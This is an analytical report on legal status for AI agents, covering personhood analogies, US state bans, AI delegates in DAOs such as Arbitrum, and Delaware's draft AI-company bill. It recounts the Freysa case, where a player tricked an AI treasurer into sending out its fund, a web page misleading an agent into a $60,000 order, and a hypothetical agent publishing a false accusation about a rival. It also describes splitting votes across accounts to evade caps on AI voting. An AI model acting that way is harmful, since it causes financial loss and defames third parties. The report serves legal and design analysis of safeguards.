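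Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, quotes a description of the *peculium* as a "proto-limited liability company", but considers slave law a poor basis for a modern legal status. The comparison between slaves and programs also has practical weaknesses. Slaves could sometimes buy their freedom with savings from the *peculium*, which gave them a reason to trade carefully. A program has no such reason unless its developer supplies one. An owner who keeps a copy of a harmful program also loses nothing by handing it over.

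Maritime law lets a court arrest a ship that has, for example, damaged a pier. If nobody pays the claim, the court can sell the ship. Leibo and colleagues explain that this practice developed because shipowners are often abroad or hidden behind shell companies. They suggest that a court could similarly seize the operating funds of an AI agent with no identifiable owner, or "arrest" its software. Alexander and colleagues deny that such lawsuits make a ship a person, or that the case *422 Casks of Wine* made the casks responsible. The court's ruling simply binds everyone with an interest in the property, including people it cannot find.

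Ships are a weak comparison for software on either view, because a ship is worth money and cannot be copied, while a court that seizes one copy of an agent may get a worthless file. The agent's bank balance is a much better target, but a court can freeze a bank account without treating the agent as a person.

The Whanganui River in New Zealand became a legal person in 2017, after more than a century of Māori campaigning. The statute recognises the river as Te Awa Tupua, a living whole, and the local Māori people regard it as an ancestor. Two human guardians act in its name, one chosen by the Māori tribes with interests in the river and the other by the government. The government also provided a NZ$30 million fund for the river's health. Alexander and colleagues argue that the legal person is really an organisation of humans with rights and duties concerning the river. Parliament could abolish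 that organisation without removing the river itself.

The river makes no decisions, so its guardians do not have to supervise it. An agent's guardian, like any other human supervisor, would have to follow hundreds of decisions a day. The river is a better model for the AI "elder" that Leibo and colleagues imagine, which keeps a community's language and history for generations. The community might want guardians who could stop a company from deleting the elder, while a shop is unlikely to want them for a purchasing agent.

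A company has the fullest bundle of the four. Besides owning property, making contracts and suing, it can borrow and be held criminally liable. If its owners have limited liability, the law gives creditors some protection in return. The company usually has to show its limited liability in its name, for example with "Ltd", and courts occasionally make owners pay the company's debts if they have abused the arrangement.

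Companies are the closest commercial precedent for AI personhood, but they consist of humans and act through them. A fine on a company works because its managers fear losing their jobs and its shareholders fear losing their money. As Chesterman notes, humans make an AI system but are not part of it, and its makers might lose nothing if the system itself had to pay the fine.

### Electronic persons and other limited forms

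In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a special legal status for robots in the long run, under which the most sophisticated ones might become "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". The resolution also mentioned compulsory insurance and a compensation fund, neither of which requires a new kind of legal person. Hundreds of AI experts objected to electronic personhood in an open letter, calling it inappropriate on legal and ethical grounds.

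An expert group advising the Commission rejected the idea in 2019, concluding that AI systems did not need legal personality, and the Parliament itself took that position in an October 2020 resolution on liability. In 2022 the Commission proposed an AI liability directive that would have made it easier to sue people and companies, but in 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the proposal. The EU's revised rules on defective products, which member countries must apply from 9 December 2026, treat software as a product, so an injured consumer can claim from the software's manufacturer without proving negligence. The rules cover harm to individuals, so they would not help the rival supplier get compensation for lost business.

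Leibo and colleagues want lawmakers to choose powers to suit each problem. One example is "sanctionability without suffrage", where an agent could be penalized but could not vote. They also require the agent to be "addressable", so that a court or an injured party can find it, for example through official registration or a cryptographic address.

Their strongest case is the agent that keeps earning money after its owner dies. But that money normally passes to the owner's heirs or, if there are none, to the state, so a court could pay the victim from the estate. Personhood would help mainly if nobody could discover who the owner was, and a rule that lets courts seize unclaimed accounts might solve that narrower problem more simply.

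Baeyaert's *Beyond Personhood* proposes recognising AI systems only in particular high-stakes fields, such as finance and medical diagnosis, and keeping humans ultimately accountable. A trading program could then have legal status at a stock exchange but not in a hospital. This limits the damage a badly designed status could do. But if a bank must answer for the program anyway, a licensing rule for the bank could achieve much of the same result.

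Chesterman's 2026 chapter describes a more modest option, which he calls functional recognition. Agents in limited fields such as trading or logistics could act on behalf of humans but never in their own name, and those humans would remain liable. This is very close to officially recognised delegated authority. Chesterman also suggests an international charter, so that one country could not unsettle the others by recognising AI systems on its own. He thinks all states should refrain from granting personhood at present.

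Alexander and colleagues separate these limited forms from what they call legal identity. The law creates juristic persons and can change or abolish them. Legal identity is the recognition of a natural person, which under international law brings basic rights such as life, due process and freedom from slavery. A legislature could give a purchasing agent a bank account without implying anything about its moral worth, but if it granted the agent legal identity, the shop could no longer own it.

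One argument for AI legal personhood is that treating every future AI system as an object could make the law incoherent. For example, people may try to marry companion robots, leave them money or set them free. The argument applies only to advanced systems that a court could tell apart as individuals, which excludes many present agents. If a company ran forty identical copies of an agent, it would first have to explain which copy was the person.

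### What four American states exclude

Chesterman's list of options also includes a law reserving personhood for humans and their institutions. Four American states have passed similar laws. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026), an opinion piece against such laws, counts bills in 12 states since 2022.

| State | Year passed | Effect on AI | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|---|
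| Idaho | 2022 | Bars the grant of personhood | Companies keep their status |
| North Dakota | 2023 | Excludes AI from the general definition of "person" | Another statute could define the word differently |
| Utah | 2024 | Bars courts, agencies, local governments and the legislature from granting or recognising personhood | The legislature could repeal the law |
| Tennessee | 2026 | Excludes AI, software and machines from the general definition of "person" | Another statute could define the word differently |

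AI was a minor concern in the earliest of these laws. The sponsor of Idaho's law, Representative Tammy Nichols, was mainly worried about rights for animals and nature, but she also told colleagues that a planned brothel in Texas was about to give its robots workers' rights. Liebman found no sign that anyone had proposed this. Nichols's first draft denied personhood to all "animals", which would have included humans, so she replaced it with a bill that referred to "nonhuman animals". The new bill also had a clause to protect companies.

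That clause, in Idaho Code's *Personhood Status* (2023), protects legal and business entities that Idaho recognised before 1 July 2022. It covers ordinary companies on any sensible reading, but it might not cover a new type of entity created especially for AI agents.

Two of the four laws that AI Frontiers describes as bans are definitions, which are weaker than bans. North Dakota's original bill would have denied both AI and companies personhood "or any right personhood entails", according to the North Dakota Legislative Assembly. Legislators replaced this with a definition of "person" for interpreting the state's statutes, which applies unless the context requires otherwise or another law defines the word differently. The definition includes organisations, so companies still count as persons.

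Tennessee's law also became narrower. The original bill would also have defined "life" and "natural person", but an amendment on 6 April 2026 left only the provision excluding AI and machines from the definition of "person", according to LegiList's *SB 837*. The bill passed the House 93 to 2 and the Senate 26 to 6, and became law later that month. Its sponsors had cited robot chief executives as a reason for it, according to Tennessee House GOP's *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026), but the definition alone does not stop a company from giving a program the title of chief executive.

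Utah's law is the strictest. It defines legal personhood as the legal rights and obligations of an individual or any other person. The Nonhuman Rights Project, an animal rights group, challenged the law in January 2025, but a trial court dismissed the case that May as one it could not decide.

The Idaho and Utah laws leave unclear which separate powers they forbid. Liebman asks whether they rule out any incident of personhood, all of them together, or just enough to make an entity a person. The first reading conflicts with other laws in both states. Both protect animals from cruelty, and Utah lets people set up trusts for their pets, so an animal can benefit from property without being a person. The second reading would forbid almost nothing, since even human infants lack some incidents. The third sets no clear line, so a Utah court could not tell from the text whether a statute imposing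 a single duty on AI agents, such as a duty not to commit fraud, would count as recognising personhood.

None of the four laws prevents a shop from using an agent, or an injured person from suing the shop. AI Frontiers also notes that the laws do not settle whether an AI agent may run a company that is itself a legal person.

More recent bills are clearer because they name particular powers. Bills in Ohio, Missouri and Wisconsin declare AI systems "non-sentient" and would stop them from marrying, owning property, holding corporate office or bearing responsibility for harm. By September 2026, Wisconsin's bill had failed, as had Missouri's when the legislative session ended in May. Ohio's can still pass before the legislature's term ends on 31 December. *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (James, 2026) reports that Kentucky Representative Adrielle Camuel has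 announced a bill under which AI would not be a person and nobody could use it as a shield from criminal liability. The legislature does not meet again until January 2027.

AI Frontiers favors narrow bans, for example on AI voting or marriage, because lawmakers may later want to grant AI some of the other powers. A ban on property ownership has a clearer purpose than a declaration about sentience, which a legislature has no special ability to judge. But the ban would prevent an agent from holding money to compensate people it harms.

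### An agent that can own money and be sued

Suppose a state lets the agent in the purchasing case own money and be sued for its own torts, but gives it no other powers. Utah's legislature would probably have to change the 2024 law to do this. The shop then transfers $20,000 of its $80,000 to the agent.

The shop remains responsible for the $60,000 order. The agent cannot make contracts in its own name, so the supplier has no claim on the agent's $20,000.

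The rival supplier can now sue the agent itself over the false accusation. If a court finds that the agent published the accusation carelessly, the rival wins a judgment for $600,000. How much it can collect depends on whether the shop is liable too. The table excludes the oil order and assumes that nobody has insurance.

| Who is liable | The agent owns nothing | The agent owns $20,000 |
|---|---|---|
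| Nobody | $0 | $0 |
| The agent only | $0 | $20,000 |
| The shop only | $80,000 | $60,000 |
| Both | $80,000 | $80,000 |

The new status helps the rival if the shop was careful, because the rival can collect $20,000 it would otherwise not get. But the transfer adds nothing to the total. If the state also made the agent the only possible defendant, a rival that could have proved the shop's carelessness would lose $60,000. Compulsory insurance for $600,000 would cover the whole loss, but the state could require the shop to buy it without letting the agent own anything.

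The state would also need to stop the shop from taking the money back the day before the judgment. Under Roman law, a master who fraudulently emptied a slave's fund still owed creditors what he had removed. If the shop shuts the agent down, someone would have to pay the agent's creditors before returning the balance to the shop, as a liquidator does when a company closes. If a thief emptied the account, a human guardian would have to recover the money because the agent cannot sue.

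Adding the power to make contracts would change who bears the $60,000 loss. If the agent bought the oil in its own name, the supplier and the rival would share the agent's $20,000 in proportion to their claims, with about $1,800 going to the supplier and about $18,200 to the rival. The shop would keep its other $60,000 unless a court found it liable as well.

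## Agents in decentralised autonomous organisations

An AI agent can control money on a blockchain without legal personhood. A decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO) is a group whose rules and treasury run through programs on a blockchain. These programs accept votes and payment orders without checking who or what sent them, so an agent can vote in a DAO or manage its funds even in Utah, which bars legal personhood for AI.

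### How a DAO works

Members of a DAO usually hold tradable tokens that carry votes. Lido is a DAO that pools its users' cryptocurrency, earns rewards on it and keeps a share. *Samuels v. Lido DAO* (2024), a ruling by the US District Court for the Northern District of California, describes how Lido's founders created one billion tokens in 2020, put 36% in the treasury and gave the rest to themselves and early investors. Members have votes in proportion to the tokens they hold.

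A member of a DAO might propose paying a programmer $40,000. The other members vote over several days, and if the proposal passes, a smart contract (a program stored on a blockchain) can send the money without a treasurer's signature. Some DAOs instead vote on an ordinary website and rely on a few trusted people to carry out the decision.

Members who don't want to follow every proposal can lend their votes to a delegate. Delegates in Arbitrum, a DAO that governs a network built on Ethereum, held 320 million votes in March 2025, according to Dune's *Arbitrum DAO*. To pass, a proposal there needs more than half of the votes and a minimum turnout.

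Few DAO members vote. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which average participation was 6.3% and the top tenth of voters controlled 76.2% of the voting power. Another study, of the DAOs Compound and Uniswap, found that as few as three to five voters could determine most results. An agent that reads every proposal and always votes could therefore gain a lot of influence with a fairly small holding.

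### A key instead of a name

Unlike a bank account, an ordinary Ethereum account can be opened without identification. It requires only a private key, a secret number used to sign each transaction. The signature proves that the sender had the key, but not whether the sender is a person, a company or a program. A program can also create a thousand keys in seconds.

Xia and colleagues describe newer accounts that are programs and can have their own rules. A DAO could give its agent a key that works only for payments of up to $5,000 and expires on Friday. As with an AP2 mandate, the limit would hold even if a web page fooled the agent.

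### Assistants, token holders and treasurers

An agent in a DAO can advise members, vote for them, hold tokens in its own account or manage the treasury.

An assistant has no votes but might summarise proposals. *DAO-enabled decentralized physical AI* (2026) notes that it could also flag a proposal whose code does not match its description. That would help the many members who cannot read code. In May 2025, House of Stake, which governs the NEAR blockchain, was exploring an assistant that would summarise proposals and make recommendations.

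*DAO-AI* (2025) tested agents' judgment on 3,383 past proposals from eight DAOs. The agents' choices matched the final outcome in about 93% of cases, but most proposals that reach a vote pass, so a program that always voted yes would also score well. An assistant can also influence outcomes without voting. If four large holders decide most votes and all of them read its summary, a mistake in it could change the result.

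Truth Terminal, a chatbot that posts on the social network X, is an early example of software with its own funds, although it was not part of a DAO. In July 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen sent it $50,000 in bitcoin. That October, strangers sent it tokens of a joke cryptocurrency it had promoted, and its holdings rose above $1 million on paper. A program cannot own property, so in law the money probably belonged to its creator, Andy Ayrey. But if its crypto wallet had held a DAO's tokens, it could have voted with them like any other holder.

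Freysa, an agent in an online game in November 2024, shows what can go wrong with an AI treasurer. Freysa was instructed never to release the money in its fund, and players paid to send it messages asking for the money. After 481 failed attempts, a player got Freysa to treat its function for sending money as one for receiving it, and Freysa sent the player the whole fund, about $47,000.

Xia and colleagues report that bAI Fund, an investment project, runs its agents inside secure hardware that can prove which program is running. This protects against someone secretly replacing the agent. It would not have protected Freysa's fund, because the player deceived the original agent without replacing it.

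*QOC DAO* (2025) proposes removing human decisions altogether. In the last stage of its design, agents representing different stakeholder groups score each proposal, and the DAO accepts the combined score as final. None of the five AI governance systems that Xia and colleagues discuss, all from 2024 and 2025, had run in a live DAO with real stakes.

### Arbitrum's AI delegates

Arbitrum tried AI delegates with real votes. In September 2024 its members agreed to lend 7 million ARB tokens from the treasury for a year to Event Horizon, a project meant to give small holders more influence. The tokens were worth about $3.5 million at Event Horizon's rough price of 50 cents each. People could join a pool and vote in it, and the pool then voted as a single bloc. Event Horizon reports that only about 10 to 15 people voted on the average proposal in the first six months.

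It then introduced AI delegates. An owner answered a few questions about her preferences. Her agent then read each proposal and the forum discussion, voted in the pool and recorded its reasons. She could preview the vote and override it. Within two weeks, the number of voters rose from 10 to 150, each representing about 43,000 ARB.

Event Horizon explained the change by saying users want a voice but "don't want to 'do governance'". The same reluctance makes the override a weak safeguard, since an owner who has no time for proposals is unlikely to check her agent's votes. Event Horizon took continued use as a sign that owners were satisfied, but the agents kept voting until told to stop, so an owner who had forgotten about hers would also have looked satisfied.

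It also argued that 1,000 agents with 95% accuracy would represent members better than 10 people voting for themselves. That assumes the agents make different mistakes, which is doubtful if they all run on the same model.

Just before the full switch to agents, someone used multiple accounts to influence the pool, which is known as a Sybil attack. About 30 accounts voted in that vote, so controlling 16 would have been enough to direct all 7 million ARB.

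L2BEAT, a company that analyses networks such as Arbitrum, pointed out that members had never approved the move to AI. It called a vote on whether to keep the loan, cut it to 100,000 ARB or end it, and voting opened on 29 May 2025. Voters chose the cut, and the people holding the tokens began returning 6.9 million of them to the treasury, according to *Proposal to Adjust the Voting Power of the Arbitrum Community Pool*.

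Withdrawal was easy because Event Horizon had never held the tokens. A separate group held them for the DAO and could also veto the pool's votes. If the tokens had been in an account that only the agents could access, Arbitrum would have needed the agents' cooperation to get them back.

The idea has since gained the support of Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum. According to BeTrueCore's *Vitalik Buterin proposes that AI votes for us*, he suggested in February 2026 that personal AI agents vote on behalf of DAO members. BeTrueCore is developing a rival system in which people cast their own votes.

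### A cap on AI votes

Xia and colleagues propose that a DAO limit the combined voting power of AI agents. Their "bounded influence" condition is

*W*(AI) ≤ *τ* × *W*(all),

where *W*(AI) is the total weight of the AI voters, *W*(all) is the total weight of all voters, and *τ* is a fraction between 0 and 1 that the DAO chooses. They found no DAO that enforces such a cap.

Suppose a DAO has 1,000,000 tokens and caps agents' holdings at *τ* = 20%. Agents hold 180,000 tokens, or 18%, which is within the limit. But if agents vote all their tokens and humans vote only a tenth of theirs, agents cast 180,000 of the 262,000 votes, or 69%. The DAO should therefore apply the cap to the votes cast on each proposal. If humans cast 82,000 votes, the agents' votes could then count for at most 20,500.

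Either version is easy to evade. Suppose an investor buys 150,000 more tokens from human members and divides them among 50 new accounts, each run by a copy of her agent. If she does not label the accounts as AI, the DAO still counts 18% of tokens as held by agents, although the true share is now 33%.

Splitting a holding across accounts hides votes, and it also creates them under rules other than one vote per token. To reduce the power of rich members, some DAOs use quadratic voting, in which an account's votes equal the square root of its tokens. The table shows the effect of dividing 10,000 tokens equally between accounts.

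| Voting rule | Votes from one account | Votes from 100 accounts |
|---|---|---|
| One vote per token | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Quadratic voting | 100 | 1,000 |
| One vote per account | 1 | 100 |

To enforce a cap, a DAO must distinguish AI voters from humans and recognise accounts that belong to the same owner. Xia and colleagues conclude that no current standard guarantees this. Registries such as ERC-8004 cover only agents whose owners choose to register them. A person who always clicks the option her agent recommends would still count as a human voter.

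Event Horizon tried to detect copies by tracking network addresses and comparing owners' conversations with their agents, but admitted that it could not be certain each agent had a different human behind it. These checks also let the operator read voters' instructions and freeze their accounts. Event Horizon also proposed that the pool abstain whenever it was likely to decide a contentious vote. That would make the pool safe, but its members could vote only when their votes would not change the outcome.

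Arbitrum avoided these problems by reducing the loan. Because it limited the total votes it lent across all the accounts, it did not have to find out who was behind each one. The remaining 100,000 ARB was about 0.03% of the votes that delegates held. Such a limit does not stop agents from buying their own tokens, though.

### Who answers for a DAO

In August 2021 the company bZeroX transferred control of its platform for risky bets on cryptocurrencies to what became Ooki DAO. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American derivatives markets, alleged that the founders thought this would shield the platform from US law. In *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Ooki DAO* (2023), a California federal court treated the DAO as an unincorporated association, a group that acts together without forming a company, and therefore as a "person" that the CFTC could sue. CFTC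 (2023) reports that the court ordered the DAO to pay $643,542 and shut down its website.

Nobody defended Ooki DAO against the CFTC's lawsuit. A lawyer in Blockworks' *Ooki DAO loses to CFTC after refusal to contest case* explains that anyone who did might have shown that they were a member and become personally liable. The court decided the case without hearing a defence, so the ruling has limited value as a precedent.

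The Lido case examined more closely who the members are. Andrew Samuels bought about 132 Lido tokens in 2023, lost money and sued, arguing that Lido should have registered them as securities. A company that responded to the suit argued that Lido was just software and could not be sued. Judge Vince Chhabria replied that the complaint described an organisation run by people, with a treasury and more than 70 employees.

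In November 2024 Judge Chhabria allowed the case against Lido to continue on the theory that it was a general partnership. Under California law, two or more people who run a business together for profit can form a general partnership without intending to, and each partner is normally liable for all its debts. Three investment firms remained in the case because they had allegedly taken part in running Lido. Chhabria dismissed a fourth, Robot Ventures, because the complaint alleged only that it had bought tokens.

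Miles Jennings, a lawyer at the crypto arm of one of the three firms, said in The Defiant's *California Rules Governance Participants Are Liable for Lido DAO's Actions* that even a forum post might now make someone liable. That overstates the ruling, since Samuels's theory covered only people who could participate meaningfully. DL News quotes a lawyer who says the ruling sets no precedent.

The distinction between buying tokens and taking part in governance still matters to a large investor with an AI delegate. If her agent votes on every proposal and comments in the forum, it creates a record of active participation. A court that attributes the agent's acts to her might find that she had become a partner, even if she had never read a proposal.

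### Wyoming and the Marshall Islands

*What Are the Legal Risks of Running a DAO* (Hoppe, 2026) recommends that DAOs adopt a recognised legal form to protect their members. Wyoming and the Marshall Islands have created forms specifically for DAOs.

| Legal form | Year of the law | Main features | Who normally owes the DAO's debts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | Courts may treat the DAO as a partnership | The partners, without limit |
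| Wyoming limited liability company | 2021 | Must register and keep a local agent for legal papers | The company |
| Wyoming nonprofit association | 2024 | Needs at least 100 members and cannot pay dividends | The association |
| Marshall Islands limited liability company | 2022 | Must register, and can be for-profit or nonprofit | The company |

Wyoming's nonprofit association can own property and be sued in its own name. It can earn money but must use it for its nonprofit purpose. It can exist without registering with the state, so an injured person may still struggle to find someone to receive a claim.

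None of these forms clearly lets an AI agent become a member, and Xia and colleagues list this as an open question for Wyoming's DAOs. The safer reading is that the person who owns the agent is the member, and that a hundred copies of one agent do not meet the requirement for a hundred members.

A legal form gives an injured person a defendant, but it also protects the members' own money. An outsider with a large claim may therefore do better against an unregistered DAO if she can identify a wealthy partner.

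### Public records and irreversible payments

A blockchain publicly records every payment and vote made on it. An investigator could see that a DAO's agent sent $60,000 at 14:07 and follow the money from one account to the next. Few ordinary companies make their accounts this public. But, as with the ERC-8004 registry, the trail may lead only to a wallet with no name attached.

No bank can reverse a payment made by a decentralised autonomous organisation. In 2016 an attacker took about $50 million in cryptocurrency from an early organisation called The DAO. Most of the Ethereum network agreed to change the blockchain to recover the money, but a shop that places a bad order cannot expect the same remedy. Delaying large payments is more practical. If the treasury's program waits three days before sending a large sum, members have time to notice the payment and cancel it.

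### The shop as a DAO

Suppose the shop in the purchasing case is a DAO with 120 members and an $80,000 treasury, and its agent holds the key to the treasury account. If the $5,000 limit is only in the agent's instructions, the misleading page can lead the agent to pay $60,000 at once. The DAO may have good grounds to cancel the contract, but it must persuade the supplier or a court to return the money. If the account itself enforced the $5,000 limit, along with a total limit, it would block the payment.

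The rival supplier has a $600,000 claim over the false accusation, but it still has to prove carelessness. The public record could help, because if the members voted on the blockchain to let the agent publish reviews without approval, the rival can see the proposal and which accounts supported it.

The table shows what the rival could collect if it won, assuming no insurance and no refund for the oil. The wealthy partner in the first row can pay the whole claim.

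| Type of DAO | Limit only in the agent's instructions | Limit in the account |
|---|---|---|
| Partnership with a wealthy partner the rival can identify | $600,000 | $600,000 |
| Wyoming nonprofit association | $20,000 | $80,000 |
| No legal form and nobody the rival can identify | $0 | $0 |

In the second row, the weaker limit costs the rival $60,000, because the supplier has its money before the rival gets a judgment. In the third row, the rival can see the treasury's balance on the blockchain but cannot collect any of it without finding someone who controls the key.

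## Companies run by an AI agent

An AI agent cannot own property or be a director of a Delaware corporation, but it might control a company that owns property. The company would hold the money, sign the contracts and face any lawsuits, and the agent would make the decisions. Lawyers have argued since 2014 about whether American law already allows this with no human in charge. Delaware officials now propose a new kind of company for this purpose, the artificial intelligence company (AIC).

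### A company with no members

The members who own an American limited liability company (LLC) sign an operating agreement that sets out how it will run, and the law gives them great freedom over the terms. In 2014 the law professor Shawn Bayern described how someone could use that freedom to put software in control of a company. A person forms an LLC as its only member, signs an operating agreement that commits the company to do whatever a particular program decides, and then resigns. The company is still a legal person bound by the agreement, but nobody is left who could change the agreement or overrule the program.

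The program would use the company's legal status without gaining any of its own. If it decided to buy a warehouse, for example, the company would own the warehouse.

The last member's resignation is the difficult step. Many states follow a model act under which an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without a member. The act does not clearly prevent an operating agreement from changing that rule, so Bayern's argument might work in those states. The argument is weaker in Delaware, where an LLC normally dissolves unless someone takes the last member's place within 90 days. One way around both rules is to form two companies that own each other, so that each has a member although no human owns either.

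Matthew Scherer, an American lawyer, rejected Bayern's argument in 2019, partly because legislatures wrote these laws for companies with people behind them. Banking is a practical obstacle too. American banks generally have to identify a human who controls a company before opening an account for it, so a memberless company might have to keep its money in cryptocurrency.

In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), the law professor Lynn LoPucki thought such companies were possible and warned that they would have their greatest advantage in crime and terrorism, since the threat of prison does not deter software. He also doubted that a ban would work. States and countries compete for the fees companies pay to register, and a company registered in one place can usually do business in others, so one permissive jurisdiction could defeat everyone else's ban.

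Gervais and Nay were more hopeful in *Artificial Intelligence and Interspecific Law*, a 2023 article in Science. They argued that the law in several states does not clearly stop an agent from running a company that no human controls, according to *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026). This claim is cautious, because the law may still not allow what it does not clearly forbid. John Nay is the founder of Norm Ai, which sells AI for legal and regulatory compliance. Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State, whose office registers the state's companies. Government Technology reports that she told the state's AI commission that an agent probably could not start an LLC in Delaware because of the "human touches" in the state's rules.

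### Delaware's draft bill

A 2025 joint resolution in Delaware was a step toward an AI "sandbox", a supervised trial in which a state relaxes some of its rules, but the sandbox itself would need legislation (Delaware News, 2025). In April 2026, the investor Mark Cuban posted on X that a state should let anyone form a company using an AI agent and a stablecoin, a type of digital currency. Delaware's governor, Matt Meyer, replied "On it!" and linked to the sandbox initiative, according to Spotlight Delaware.

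The resulting draft, the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), is dated 2 June. Nobody had introduced it in the legislature by 19 November, according to Quinn's *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (2026). State Representative Cyndie Romer told Spotlight Delaware that legislators would not consider it before 2027. To pass, it would need the votes of three-fifths of the members of each house because it imposes a tax.

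An AIC would have exactly one member, which funds it, and a manager, which must be an AI agent. The draft defines an agent as software that pursues set goals "without routine human supervision or intervention". An AIC could own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Under the draft, only the member could start a lawsuit in the company's name, though Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez describe the company as suing at the agent's direction.

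Bayern's memberless company could not be an AIC, because an AIC dissolves when it has no member. An AIC also cannot be the member of another AIC. But the wording would still allow two AICs to each own an ordinary LLC, with each LLC as the member of the other AIC, so that no human owned any of the four companies. The committee that approves applications could refuse such an arrangement, but requiring every AIC to ultimately have a human owner would be safer.

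An individual can be a member under the draft's general rules but not during the sandbox trial, because only an "entity" may apply and the definition excludes individuals. A shop owner would therefore have to apply through a company. The same definition limits who an AIC may deal with, since it may test its business only with counterparties, which must also be entities. Read literally, this would let an AIC sell olive oil to a restaurant chain but not to a home cook. The drafters may not have intended that, since AICs must also tell their counterparties where to send consumer complaints.

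To form an AIC, the member files a public certificate that names the member and describes the company's purpose in reasonable detail. The purpose can be any lawful business except banking. The member becomes liable if it allows business that it knew, or should have known, was outside that purpose. A reporter asked John Mark Zeberkiewicz, the corporate lawyer and main drafter, whether an AIC could run a small nuclear power plant. He said "fair enough", but added that he did not think a real company would do so.

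The agent must document every action in a signed record. The member can read these records but has no specific duty to do so. An agent that took 400 actions a day would produce 292,000 records in a two-year test. The records could help a court establish what happened, but they would prevent a mistake only if somebody read them in time.

Before dealing with a supplier, an AIC must disclose the member's name and contact details, the liability protection, the date the test ends and the fact that Delaware does not endorse the business. A supplier that goes ahead accepts that any dispute over the deal must go to Delaware's Court of Chancery, a specialist business court with no jury. The rival supplier in the purchasing case would not get this notice, because it never deals with the AIC. But once it knew which AIC had published the accusation, it could find the member in the public register and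 deliver its lawsuit to the local office that every AIC must have.

The draft's strongest provisions cover how to end the role. An applicant must swear that it is technically able to terminate the agent, and must submit a plan for meeting the AIC's obligations if the test ends early. The Secretary of State can suspend a test immediately and order the AIC dissolved. A creditor can also ask the Court of Chancery to dissolve an AIC that is short of capital or acting outside its purpose. The member must then collect the company's assets, pay its debts and close its affairs, whereas nobody has a comparable duty when the owner of an ordinary shopping agent deletes it.

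The trial would last 30 months, and each company's test would last at most 24 months. The table assumes the trial starts as late as the draft allows.

| Event | Months after enactment |
|---|---|
| Sandbox opens | 6 |
| Last chance to begin a full 24-month test | 12 |
| Sandbox closes | 36 |
| Act expires, unless legislators extend it | 36 |
| Final report due | Up to 42 |

Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez promise legislators a "full record" for deciding what to do next, but the final report might arrive six months after the Act expires, and interim reports are optional. The draft also gives AICs perpetual duration without explaining what happens to any still open when the Act ends.

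### What a court would presume about the agent

The draft partly solves the problem of proving what software knew or intended. A court would presume that the agent and its AIC know any fact the agent has, retains or can derive from its structure, abilities and training. It would also presume that the agent intended its acts and any consequences a prudent person could reasonably have foreseen.

Suppose the shop in the purchasing case is a Delaware company. It puts its purchasing agent into an AIC, which buys stock from suppliers and resells it to the shop. The agent again repeats a competitor's claim about the rival's olive oil in a public review. The AIC could hardly deny knowing where the claim came from. A court would also presume that the AIC intended the rival to lose business, since anyone could have foreseen that.

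It is harder to say whether the court would presume that the AIC knew the accusation was false. An agent that can search the web might have been able to find the rival's laboratory results. But if its "abilities" include everything it could have looked up, the court would presume that an AIC knows almost everything on the internet. The draft does not specify what evidence would rebut the presumption, so judges would have to set a sensible limit.

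The $60,000 order raises a question of authority that did not arise when the agent was the shop's tool. The draft makes the manager the AIC's legal agent, so it matters what the AIC had authorised. The Innovation Attorney, a newsletter, objects that the draft's duties to hold capital, keep a log and inform counterparties do not settle whether a particular contract binds the company. Ordinary agency law can fill most of that gap, because the draft leaves general legal principles in force where they do not conflict with it. A court would treat the supplier as knowing the AIC's public purpose, but not a $5,000 limit in an operating agreement the supplier had never seen. If the supplier could show apparent authority, it could probably hold the AIC to the order.

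The newsletter also describes a rule under which a contract binds the AIC only if the agent's compliance system can prove that the agent had authority. The June draft contains no such rule.

### The capital test

The member's protection depends partly on whether the AIC is "adequately capitalized". The company must be able to stay in business, have enough capital for the work it does and pay its debts on time. It must also meet two numerical conditions. Let *A* be its total assets, *L* its ordinary debts, *C* its contingent liabilities (sums it may or may not turn out to owe) and *M* a minimum amount that the Secretary of State sets. The conditions are

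*A* > *L* + *C* + *M* and cash ≥ *M*.

Suppose the shop has $80,000 and puts $40,000 of it into the AIC, and the minimum is $20,000. The agent spends $10,000 on stock, buys another $10,000 of stock on credit and gets into a dispute over a $5,000 delivery charge. The first column of figures shows the result. The other two show what happens after the $60,000 oil order, depending on what the oil is worth.

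| | Before the order | Oil worth $60,000 | Oil worth $20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | $30,000 | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| Stock | $20,000 | $80,000 | $40,000 |
| **Total assets** | **$50,000** | **$110,000** | **$70,000** |
| Debts to suppliers | $10,000 | $70,000 | $70,000 |
| Disputed charge | $5,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Minimum capital | $20,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| **Amount that assets must exceed** | **$35,000** | **$95,000** | **$95,000** |
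| Margin | $15,000 | $15,000 | –$25,000 |

Before the order, the shop's assets exceeded the required amount by $15,000, but it could withdraw at most $10,000 because its cash had to stay at or above $20,000.

If the oil is worth what it cost, the order doesn't change the margin. The AIC would still fail the test if the invoice came due before it had sold enough oil to pay it, because it has only $30,000 in cash. If the oil is worth $20,000, the shop has to add more than $25,000. Much therefore depends on who values the oil, and the agent that bought it may be the one to do so. The Secretary of State can ask to inspect the AIC's records, but the draft does not require regular outside audits.

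Contingent liabilities are even harder to value. If the rival has a 10% chance of winning its $600,000 claim, an accountant might count it as $60,000, as the full $600,000, or as nothing because it will probably fail. The draft does not specify a method.

### The shield and the duty to add capital

Section 81-303 of the draft makes an AIC's debts its own. Being the member does not by itself make the member liable for them, "by way of contribution or otherwise". A court also cannot hold the member responsible by treating the AIC as its instrument or agent if the AIC had adequate capital at the time of the act. If the agent published the accusation before it ordered the oil, the AIC would have had adequate capital that day, and the shop would keep its other $40,000.

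Sections 81-402 and 81-403 seem to lead to the opposite result. The member must add enough capital to keep the AIC adequately capitalised, and a creditor may enforce that duty on the AIC's behalf. Once the rival wins its $600,000, the AIC needs assets of more than $635,000 to pass the test. It has $50,000, so the shop would have to contribute more than $585,000. If a creditor could enforce this, the shop would in effect have to pay the AIC's debt.

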